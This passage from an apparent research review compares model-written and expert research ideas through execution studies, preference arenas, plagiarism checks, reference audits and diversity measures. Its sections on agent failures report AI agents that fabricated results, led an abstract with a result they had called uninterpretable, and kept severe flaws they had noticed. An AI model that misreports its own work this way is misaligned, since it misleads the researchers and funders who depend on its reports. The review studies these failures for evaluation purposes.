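The expert ideas' scores fell only on overall quality, by 0.6 points. The model ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on all four measures, and each drop was larger than the drop for the expert ideas by a statistically significant margin.

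The reversal in the final scores is much less certain. When each idea's reviews are averaged into one score, the experts' final lead could be due to chance on every measure. The lead is statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if every review counts as a separate data point, but that test is too lenient because it treats four or five reviews of the same paper as independent. There is therefore good evidence that the model ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the expert ideas were better. Neither group scored well, since an overall score of 4 on the review form means rejection from a major conference.

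Poor execution does not explain the fall in scores. Reviewers judged the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score. However, people spent fewer hours on the model ideas than on the experts' ideas (94 against 113), which may have put those projects at a slight disadvantage.

Changes to the experiments explain a small part of the result. Model-written and expert ideas each needed about three changes, mostly to datasets, models and settings. But six of the model-written ideas included evaluations by people, such as native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, a study of role-play prompts for different cultures, the plan to use native speakers had been a major reason for high excitement scores, and reviewers of the finished paper criticised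 their absence. The main result stays the same without these six ideas.

The larger reason is that reviewers had more to judge after execution. Their praise for the proposals was often conditional on the method working. Once the ideas had been carried out, they could see that a model idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and narrow applicability, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. Expert ideas faced the same scrutiny, but their ratings fell much less, probably because experienced researchers drop many unworkable ideas before writing anything down, though the study did not test this.

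Some of the fall may also be due to chance. Before execution, the 24 model ideas led the expert ideas by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness, but the lead in the full 2024 sample was only 0.4 to 0.5. Part of the extra lead was probably noise that would have disappeared in any second review. If the model ideas had started from the full-sample lead, they would have lost a little over one point relative to the expert ideas, rather than the 1.83 that Si and colleagues report. Even this smaller drop is large on a scale where most averages fall between 4 and 6.

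### What a score before execution can predict

Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between ideas' scores before execution and their scores afterwards, which suggests that reviewers can't reliably recognise good ideas from proposals.

| Correlation between scores before and after | Model ideas | Expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
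| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The figure of −0.32 means that the more exciting model ideas tended to do worse, but with only 24 ideas it could easily be chance. The sample is also too small to show that proposal scores are useless, because a measured correlation of −0.09 across 24 ideas is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers pushes every correlation towards zero. So the scores can't be a strong guide to results, but they could still be a weak one.

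The group averages are harder to explain as noise. Reviewers scored the model ideas 0.8 points higher overall than the experts' ideas before execution, and 0.6 points lower after it. Random disagreement should mostly cancel out in an average, so something about the model-written proposals probably led reviewers to overrate them as a group.

Novelty is the clearest example of the gap between an idea's rating and its realised value. A novelty rating is a reviewer's opinion that an idea differs from earlier work, while realised value is what the research delivers. An idea may be untried because nobody thought of it, or because everyone who did could see that it would fail. Even the novelty scores of the model ideas fell by a full point after execution, although their core methods had not changed. Age doesn't easily explain the drop, since the expert ideas were equally old and their novelty scores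 did not change. Reviewers seem to have found the methods less original once they saw them worked out in detail.

*HindSight* (2026) compares a model's novelty scores for 200 generated ideas with whether those ideas matched papers published later. Ideas with higher scores matched less often, with a correlation of −0.29. This evidence is weaker than the execution study's, because a very original idea might match nothing that others publish in the next few years.

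### Newer models and the Ideation Arena

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very old by the field's standards, so these results may be weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 24 more recent setups, made up of 14 models on their own and five research agents that each ran on two different models. For each task, they gave every setup the same titles and abstracts of the works that a published paper cites, and asked for a new method. The setups could not search for anything else. Then 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 pairwise comparisons of the proposals, without knowing which setup had written which.

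Chen and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, fitted to all battles at once.

| Rank | System | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 1294 |
| 2 | AI-Researcher agent on DeepSeek V3.2 | 1277 |
| 3 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 1221 |
| 4 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1221 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 1100 |
| 17 | ResearchAgent on DeepSeek V3.2 | 911 |
| 21 | GPT-4o alone | 830 |

GPT-5.1 scores 464 points above GPT-4o, which means that experts would prefer GPT-5.1's proposal about 94% of the time (counting a tie as half a win). GPT-4o came out around the same time as the model in the 2024 study, so proposals have improved a great deal since then. GPT-5.1 and the Claude 4.5 models date from 2025 and are well behind today's strongest models.

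The AI-Researcher agent raised DeepSeek V3.2 from seventh place to second, using about seven times as much text per task. The other four agents on the same model scored below the model alone, and ResearchAgent used the most text of any system. Chen and colleagues switched off the agents' searches and outside knowledge stores to keep the comparison even, which probably hurt agents that depend on them.

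The rankings barely change when half of the experts drop out, so the leaderboard is a stable record of what experts prefer in a proposal. It is less clear that those preferences reflect the value of the research. Overall ratings were especially close to the ratings for specificity, and the top systems wrote full proposals with formulas and detailed experiments, while the weakest wrote something like an abstract. Longer proposals had a slight advantage, winning 53% to 59% of comparisons between systems of similar strength. GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in the arena, but this doesn't show that it beats an expert, because the arena contains no human-written ideas and nobody carried out any of the proposals.

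Chen and colleagues also asked 14 models to predict the experts' choices. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched 72.6% of them on overall quality, and most of the others matched between 62% and 66%. Random guessing would match about 51%. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where the best judge reached only 64.6%. Both figures are well above the 53.3% that the best model judge reached in the 2024 study, although the two tests differ.

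Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that models cannot yet reliably reproduce expert preferences, but two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time on overall quality. This percentage and Gemini's were calculated somewhat differently, so they don't prove that Gemini predicts experts better than experts predict each other. They do suggest that much of the remaining disagreement between Gemini and the experts arises because the experts disagree with each other.

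A bigger worry is that a model's verdict changes easily. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that changes to the setup, such as telling the model judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel, altered its verdict on more than half of identical pairs. Neither more reasoning nor access to related papers helped much.

### Later ideas that somebody tested

Since the execution study, several groups have tested model-written ideas in practice, though none has randomly assigned both model and expert ideas as that study did. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest in scale. It describes software that turns hundreds of written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the results to the model, which then proposes new ideas over ten rounds.

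One experiment tested a search over model-written ideas on two problems. The first was to improve how a small model learns mathematics. The starting method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best of the first 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4%. The search eventually reached 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The winning idea combined a simpler version of the standard method with careful tuning. The second problem was to train a small language model as fast as possible. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry in a long-running public contest takes 2.1 minutes.

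The model's ideas were as good as those of good students on one problem and much worse than those of a community of specialists on the other. Both problems had solutions that could be tested automatically with little effort, so, as in OpenAI's mathematics release, the system could do well even if most of its attempts failed. The average quality of the ideas, which counted against the model in the 2025 study, therefore mattered much less here.

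Smaller projects give an idea of how often model-written ideas succeed:

- *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating about ten ideas for each starting paper to get one that beat the existing method. It also cites work in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real innovations.
- GPT-4 suggested 12 drug combinations against breast cancer, and three of them worked together better than the known combinations that served as controls. In a second round, three of four further suggestions also showed a positive effect, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*.
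- *When AI Does Science* (2025) tests three hypotheses in radiation biology from KOSMOS, an autonomous research system, and reports one success, one failure and one unclear result.

None of these projects tested experts' ideas for comparison. A success rate of one in ten could be poor or respectable, because scientists' ideas often fail too, and scientists rarely publish their failures.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a harder test. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that agents can lack a good enough approach even when they have the question and the means to test their answers.

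### Were the human ideas a fair benchmark?

The experts in the 2024 study had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and they typically ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model's best ideas from a large pool were therefore compared with fairly ordinary expert ideas, even though the top five ideas each earned a $1,000 bonus. People who take part in a priority-setting exercise submit their best ideas, which would be harder to beat.

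*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written proposals with a tougher benchmark, the papers that researchers went on to publish. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026, in four areas of computer science, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers scored 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success, which fits the pattern in the execution study.

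This comparison, by contrast, is biased towards the humans. Published papers contain ideas that have already survived their experiments, so they should look more likely to succeed. The blinding was also weak. Reviewers thought that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from an AI, and that suspicion may have lowered the scores. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, outscored the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but scored lower on feasibility and expected success. With 16 proposals per model, this result is suggestive at most. A fair comparison between good expert ideas and those of a strong current model would probably fall between the two benchmarks' results.

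Models' lead in novelty may not be general either. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced research that was rigorous but less novel than people's. Reviewers who see only a proposal can also mistake unacknowledged reuse of published work for originality.

### Beyond computer science

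Nearly all of the head-to-head evidence comes from AI research, where experiments are quick and models have been trained on a great deal of relevant text. Chen and colleagues ran small trials of their arena in biology and physics, with four experts in each, and the four systems tested ranked in the same order as in computer science. This suggests that better models write better proposals in other fields too, but the trials again included no human ideas for comparison. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* has the same limitation. More than 100 research group leaders, from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated how interesting they found ideas that were all AI-generated. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does include a human comparison, since the scientists it surveyed rated hypotheses from models and from their own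 papers.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-written research plans rather than ideas. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight projects. For each project, a researcher in the field and three models from 2025 each wrote a one-page plan. Four senior physicists rated the plans blind, giving the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the model plans 3.51. Despite the nearly equal averages, the human plan won in five of the eight projects. The models did best where the human plan was weak, especially in a project on black holes whose human plan scored only 2.4. Two newer models that reviewed the same plans rated the model-written ones about a full point higher than the human ones, so a funder relying on their reviews would have concluded that the models'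 plans were clearly better.

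## What goes wrong inside a model-written proposal?

Reviewers' scores are a poor guide to how a research idea will turn out, but a careful reader can find many faults in a proposal before anyone spends money on it. Some are in the scholarship, such as uncredited reuse, false references and supposed gaps that an earlier study has filled. Others are in the design, such as a plan that nobody could carry out or a claim that no result could contradict. The evidence mostly concerns single proposals and research projects, so anyone who uses a model to draft an agenda has to run the same checks on every item.

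### Published ideas without credit

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that model-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from the system Si and colleagues built for their 2024 blind review, four example proposals they had published, and ten papers by the AI Scientist. Experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (the whole method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit.

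Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the allegedly copied papers' authors about every document the experts had scored 4 or 5. These authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents, or 24% of the total. They gave lower scores to another six, so the experts sometimes saw plagiarism where there was none. Six more cases got no reply, and counting them as plagiarism gives the paper's higher figure of 36%. If those six were confirmed at the same rate as the others, the share would be about 32%.

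One of the confirmed cases, a published example from Si and colleagues, proposed a "resonance graph" to measure a model's uncertainty. Each step matched a 2023 paper that used the ordinary term, a weighted adjacency matrix. The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the match. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that this kind of copying needs no intent, because a model can reproduce an idea from its training data in new words without any link to its source.

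The system did have a novelty check. It searched Semantic Scholar for up to 100 papers, picked the ten most relevant and had a model compare each with the proposal, but this removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out which step failed, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When two models received the disguised version together with the original, they recognised 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original through a search, they caught 51% and 69%. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies they were tried on. (All the test proposals were copies, so these figures don't show how often a check would accuse an original one.)

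The main weakness is therefore in finding the source, probably because searches miss earlier work when the proposal describes it in new terms. A better check is to restate the method in plain words, search for that, and compare the full texts. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) reports that the organisers of a large AI conference used a model to compare full papers by the same authors, and that human reviewers usually confirmed the most serious overlaps it found. Similarity between abstracts was only a moderate guide to how much the full papers overlapped.

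Gupta and Pruthi did not test any human proposals, so their 24% has no direct human comparison. Zhong and colleagues found that human papers from 2026 restated earlier approaches and research plans many times more often than proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. This is partly because research groups publish follow-ups to their own work, which is normal and not plagiarism.

It is unclear whether newer models copy less. For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a computer science professor read 30 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and considered none novel. However, the model worked from a one-line request without access to the literature, and 25 of the ideas had each been paired with a human idea that a model judge did not prefer.

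### Invented and misdescribed references

Models that write references from memory often invent them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates between 10.2% and 98.4% without web search. The five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of their references and got every detail right in only 31.8%. A typical error was a real paper with the correct first author and made-up co-authors. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time, so the rate among the references it did give was about twice its overall rate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates from 11.4% (GPT-5 mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) for ten slightly older models, so newer models show little sign of having solved this on their own.

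Reference hallucination rates are usually much lower with search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems cited and found that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Agents that write long reports after many searches did worse than models that search once (10.7% against 4.8%), but one Google agent accounted for the difference, and OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%. In a further test, giving three models a tool to check their own links cut the share of dead ones to below 1%. For one physics project, Liu and colleagues found no errors in the roughly 40 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5, although only four were among the papers that a human expert had chosen.

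*GhostCite* (2026) reports invalid citation rates of 14% to 95% across 13 models. Turning on online search did not consistently help, perhaps because a model can still write references from memory.

References are least reliable on new and little-studied topics, where a funder may most want help. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% on binge eating disorder. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, the tools invented no references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references, and nine of its ten false references were on an emerging topic.

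Search has done less to prevent citations of real papers that do not support the claim. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* took its references from a database and all of them existed, but it cited some in irrelevant places because it had read only their abstracts. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 research projects by agents and found that 19% contained citations that did not support the text. A link checker cannot catch this, so someone has to open the source and find the relevant passage. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found non-existent references spread thinly over many papers instead of concentrated in a few, which suggests that many authors copy a model's references without even checking that they exist.

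### Gaps that do not exist

Most proposals include the claim that nobody has studied their question. A search can disprove this claim but not prove it, because a study that answers the question may use different terms or be missing from the database.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on questions that published papers had already answered. When the list they received included the answering paper, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 98% to 100% of the questions as studied. When the paper was missing and the model could not name it from memory, Astra classified 11 of 14 questions as unstudied, and Sonnet 9 of 12. As with plagiarism, the models compared texts well only when they had the right text.

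With live web search, current models do much better. Zyskind's accuracy figures for six of these models imply that they misclassified 0% to about 16% of answered questions as open. That test included only 32 answered questions, and most of Zyskind's questions concern machine learning, a subject on which models are unusually strong. False gaps are probably more common in fields with less literature online. Fei and colleagues also found that agents stopped searching too early in 55% of projects.

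A model can also make the opposite error and describe an unstudied question as largely answered, which can remove a good question from an agenda. Zyskind took 40 questions from conference papers that came out after the models' training. When Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Most of the rest described related work as having already covered much of the question. Across 22 models, the more capable ones classified questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their classifications and their ordinary answers. The remedy is to get a yes-or-no verdict first and then check separately what the closest papers cover, which produced a clear answer for 95% of the questions.

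People miss prior work too. For another test, Zyskind used 20 conference submissions that had left out a closely related paper, which a reviewer then pointed out. These examples don't show how often this happens.

### Plans that would not work

Fei and colleagues gave eight agent systems 100 research tasks based on published studies, without the results. A judging agent, whose labels agreed well with those of experts on a sample of 50 projects, then searched all the files for faults. The projects include experiments and reports as well as plans, but three of the faults concern the design itself:

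| Fault | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| The measure of success does not reflect the question | 68% |
| The experiment does not test the hypothesis | 53% |
| The hypothesis could not realistically fail | 45% |

One agent needed to compare how quickly heart disease developed in different patients. It generated artificial patients with a yes-or-no label for the disease and no dates, so the data could not answer the question. Another agent planned to train an image model to guide a robot's grip. It had too little computing power, so it shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 rounds instead of the original study's 139. The robot never succeeded, and the agent concluded that the hypothesis was false, although the original method worked 82% to 91% of the time.

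Weak baselines can make a bad method look good. In a project on forecasting demand for heating and cooling, a simple model beat a neural network by 22%, but only because the network had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called the result "uninterpretable", but the abstract opened with it. In 82.5% of projects, the agent identified a severe flaw and left it in. This is a problem for systems that rely on self-criticism, which only helps if something forces a revision.

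Plans are more often needlessly demanding than impossible. Underestimating time, computing or complexity ranked below 26th among the 45 faults that Fei and colleagues counted. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) analyses 270 explanations that model judges gave for finding one system's proposals less feasible than another's. The judges often mentioned human annotation and large numbers of components, but described a proposal as infeasible in only one explanation. Agents can also attempt too little. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents tested sensible hypotheses on small, hand-made datasets and left more than half of their model budget unused.

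A reader can catch most of these problems by asking where each dataset will come from, what the new method has to beat, and what each step will cost. Judging by the execution study by Si and colleagues, human-written plans need such repairs about as often as model-written ones.

Stronger models have reduced some of these faults much more than others. Made-up results appeared in 3 of 100 projects by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. But for all eight systems, the ten most common faults included unsuitable measures and conclusions that did not follow from the method.

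### Claims that cannot fail

One of the agents that Fei and colleagues studied set out to show that research combining three technologies was an emerging field, not yet an established one. Its proposal looked rigorous because it included a numerical test, but the test could not have disproved the claim. The claim would be rejected only if, among other things, more than half of the papers in the agent's collection already combined all three technologies. The way the agent had built the collection made that impossible, and the actual share was about 0.7%.

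Many claims are too vague to test, such as a promise to "improve" care or "better understand" a disease. Readers can check a claim by asking what result would make the proposer give it up, and whether that result could plausibly occur.

### Different answers to the same request

Novelty checks by models depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested these checks on single ideas. Loosening the definition of novelty changed the accuracy score by up to 13 points, while using one call instead of the majority of three changed it by less than 5 points for every model. Getting similar results from the same prompt is therefore weak evidence that a check is stable.

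These experiments measured verdicts on fixed ideas. For an agenda, it matters more how much of a model-written priority list would reappear in a second run, which the experiments did not measure. A user can check this by making the request several times in different words and counting how often each item appears.

Human panels are inconsistent too. The NeurIPS conference twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

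### A constructed example

Suppose a model proposes the following study. (The proposal and the findings are invented.) According to the proposal, no study has tested whether a phone camera can help village health workers recognise pneumonia. The team will train a "respiratory rhythm map" on 10,000 videos of children breathing, then test the app on 500 children with a cough and compare it with health workers' unaided judgement. The app will improve care. The proposal cites five papers.

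| Check | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the method in plain words | The "rhythm map" counts breaths from chest movement, exactly as an earlier paper does | Credit the paper and use its software |
| Open all five references | One does not exist, and another studied only adults | Delete the false one and correct the claim about children |
| Search for the question under other names | A trial has already tested such an app in hospitals | Narrow the question to villages |
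| Ask about data and baselines | Nobody has the 10,000 videos, and health workers already count breaths with a timer | Drop the training and compare the app with the timer |
| Ask what would count as failure | "Improve care" rules nothing out | Predict that correct referrals will rise from 60% to 70% of pneumonia cases |
| Repeat the request in five wordings | The app appears in two lists, and a study of oxygen supplies in all five | Treat the app's rank as uncertain |

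The more precise claim also makes it possible to estimate the cost. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of children with pneumonia needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353.$$

If one in 20 children with a cough has pneumonia, the health workers would have to examine about 14,000 children to find enough cases for both groups, but the proposal allowed for only 500. The study might still be worth funding at the larger size.

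## Do models propose new directions or extend existing ones?

Models mostly extend existing directions. Given a few papers, they usually keep the papers' question and change the method, and their ideas for a research area are more alike than the papers people publish in it. The evidence covers large sets of ideas, so it is more relevant to agendas than reviewers' scores for single proposals are. But most of it compares ideas that a model wrote in minutes with published research that took people months, which probably exaggerates the difference between models and people.

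### Breadth and distance

Tang and Yang sorted papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas, such as offshore wind power and pancreatic cancer treatment, by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. From these areas they drew 11,520 sets of five seed papers from 2020 to 2025. They ran five agent designs on every set using four fairly small open models, and on a sample of sets from 2022 using GPT-5.4. This produced 219,655 usable ideas.

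To compare these ideas with human papers, they had a model restate the question and method of each idea and paper in the same format. An embedding model then converted each restatement into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

Suppose a list has only two numbers, one for how much an idea concerns vaccines and one for how much it concerns training health workers. Idea A is (1, 0), idea B is (0.8, 0.6) and idea C is (0, 1). Each list has length 1, so the distances are

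$$d(A,B) = 1 - (1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6) = 0.2$$

$$d(A,C) = 1 - (1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1) = 1$$

A and B are close, while A and C have nothing in common. B and C are 0.4 apart, so the average distance between the three ideas is 0.53. (Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and no single one has such a clear meaning.)

Tang and Yang used four measures:

- breadth: the average distance between ideas in the same research area
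- distance from the seed papers: how far an idea lies from the average of its five seed papers
- frontier coverage: the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year (the top 10% by frequency) that appear in the ideas
- expected impact: the average citation score of the 20 existing papers most similar to an idea

| Measure | Model ideas | Human papers | Which human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
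| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | Seed papers from the same area |
| Distance from seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers that cite a seed paper |
| Frontier coverage | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers that cite a seed paper |
| Expected impact | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers that cite a seed paper |

The model ideas were 7.5% less broad than the human papers, and the gap was in the same direction across all five designs and all five models. Its size is less certain, because averaging the published results for the 12 fields gives gaps of about 0.03 for breadth and 0.06 for distance, compared with 0.045 and 0.088 in the pooled data.

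The agent's design made a large difference to how far ideas lay from their seed papers. The distance was 0.265 for a single prompt and 0.382 for Agent Laboratory, which is close to the human figure. Tang and Yang suggest that literature search helps agents move further, but search is unlikely to explain Agent Laboratory's result, because their supplement describes the agent as planning from the five supplied abstracts. Its prompt also requires every plan to name the machine-learning models to use. In a field like sociology, that would move an idea away from its seed papers without making it more valuable. Agent Laboratory covered 25.0% of the next year's keywords, compared with 33.1% for the single prompt.

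### How much the comparison shows

Part of the gap in distance comes from the study's design, since no human researchers did the same task as the models. An idea that draws on five abstracts will tend to be close to their average, whoever writes it. The human papers in the comparison had to cite only one of the five seed papers, and researchers often cite a paper for a tool or a passing remark, so some of those papers are far from the seed papers because they are about something else.

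The breadth comparison is fairer because it uses papers from the same research areas. Still, the human papers came from many teams with their own data, equipment and half-finished projects, whereas several of the model ideas in each area started from the same five abstracts. Journals also select for differences from earlier work by rejecting papers that repeat it. A set of human grant proposals would be a better comparison for a funder, and it might well be narrower than a set of published papers.

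Frontier coverage measures agreement with what became popular, so an idea that nobody else pursues lowers the score, even if it is excellent. The models covered less than the human papers did, even though their training data probably included papers from the years in question.

Expected impact is the weakest of the four measures. Among human papers, a paper's citation score correlated at only 0.155 with the scores of its neighbours. The pooled gap of 0.105 is also larger than the gap for any of the five designs (0.065 to 0.081), whereas an average would normally fall within that range.

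Mathematics was the only field where model ideas were not narrower than human papers. Their breadth was 0.008 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mathematics was an exception only on breadth and expected impact. Model ideas in the field were still closer to their seed papers than later human work was, and they covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The four open models have between 8 and 35 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 accounts for only about 1% of the runs. GPT-5.4 is the strongest of the five but had the lowest breadth (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers), although its ideas landed among papers about as highly cited as the human follow-on work. One model tested on one year's papers cannot establish a trend, and today's best models are considerably stronger, but these results give no reason to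 assume that the narrowness disappears as models improve.

### Old questions and new connections

Tang and Yang also had a model check whether each idea's question and method already appeared in the seed papers. It judged the method new in 90.4% of the ideas, but the question new in only 10.5%. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. The low share of new questions is the most direct evidence that models extend existing directions, but there is no matching figure for human papers. Most of those probably keep an existing question too, so it is unclear how unusual 10.5% is.

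In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compare the kinds of ideas that models and people produce. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications* and had a model extract each paper's main idea and the four to eight earlier works that most likely led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and had each model propose its own idea.

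Another model gave every idea two labels. The first describes why the research is worth doing: a contradiction, a missing explanation, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, separate lines of work to connect, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. The second describes the contribution: combining existing work, extending its scope, making it more robust, developing a formal theory, measuring something, building a tool, or optimising.

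| Share of ideas | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| – machine learning only | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| – Nature Communications only | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| – machine learning only | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| – Nature Communications only | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

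In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main operation in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely to replace one component of an existing method (9.1% against 0.9%) or to separate two things that earlier work had treated as one (2.3% against 0.2%). Both operations require knowing which part of a method is causing trouble, and people often learn that by using the method.

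A model that is given six abstracts and told to find gaps across them will naturally look for links between them, while a researcher may start from an experiment that failed. Chen and colleagues also reconstructed the six abstracts from the finished paper, so the researchers never had that particular list in front of them. The labels seem reasonably sound. Two members of Chen's team checked 150 of them and mostly agreed, although they could see the model's label when they judged it, which tends to raise agreement.

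Connecting two literatures can be very good research, and it was the purpose of Swanson's literature-based discovery. By the same model's ratings, ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones. A reviewer who read them one at a time might find nothing wrong. The problem appears in a list of 100 ideas, where half or more are proposals to connect things and few are proposals to measure something or find out why an accepted method fails.

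Asking a second model for ideas adds limited variety. Given the same abstracts, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas that were more similar to each other (average similarity 0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78, respectively).

### Missing null hypotheses

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, which the other studies of ideas have mostly neglected. They started from 121,640 preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). A model extracted the scientific puzzle and the background from each one, and software removed cases that gave away the authors' own hypothesis. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses that might solve these puzzles, which people had already chosen. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings of model hypotheses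 based on their own papers.

Ordinary chat models tended to give very similar hypotheses for the same puzzle. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a significantly wider range. Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether that range was narrower or broader than the scientists'. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models among them, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, are the closest to those in use now. The similarity of the chat models' hypotheses may therefore be weak evidence about current systems.

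The second finding, that models propose null hypotheses less often than scientists do, held for every model, including two research agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues use "null hypothesis" to mean a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, for example that a vitamin supplement does not reduce deaths from pneumonia. Scientists seldom propose such hypotheses either. Models probably do so even less often because journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data.

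Some of the difference may come from the setup. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors already knew their results and may have worded their hypotheses to fit them. Many puzzles also leave little room for a null answer. For example, one asks why group loans have higher repayment rates than individual loans, which assumes that there is a difference.

Models propose few null hypotheses unprompted, and this gap is easy to overlook in an agenda because every item can look sensible. For example, a health ministry spends much of its budget on treatments already in use, some of which probably do not work. Research to find out which ones would start from the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect. Anyone drawing up an agenda can ask a model for such hypotheses directly.

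### Which ideas scientists would adopt

The people who choose among models' ideas can narrow the range further. Bao and colleagues asked scientists how willing they would be to adopt each hypothesis, on a scale from 1 to 9. Willingness was 0.31 points higher for each extra point a hypothesis scored on its probability of being true, but only 0.13 points higher for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, gave novelty a lot of weight and feasibility hardly any. The most natural explanation is that people like novelty in a proposal that somebody else will have to carry out.

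Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. When the cosine similarity to their own hypothesis rose by 0.1, their willingness rose by about 0.13 points, with the three quality ratings held constant. The effect is small and may not reflect vanity, because the scientists had already run their studies and so had some evidence about whether a similar hypothesis was true. But if a funder asks established researchers to pick from a long list of model-generated ideas, the ideas furthest from current work will be at a disadvantage.

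### Narrowing across whole fields

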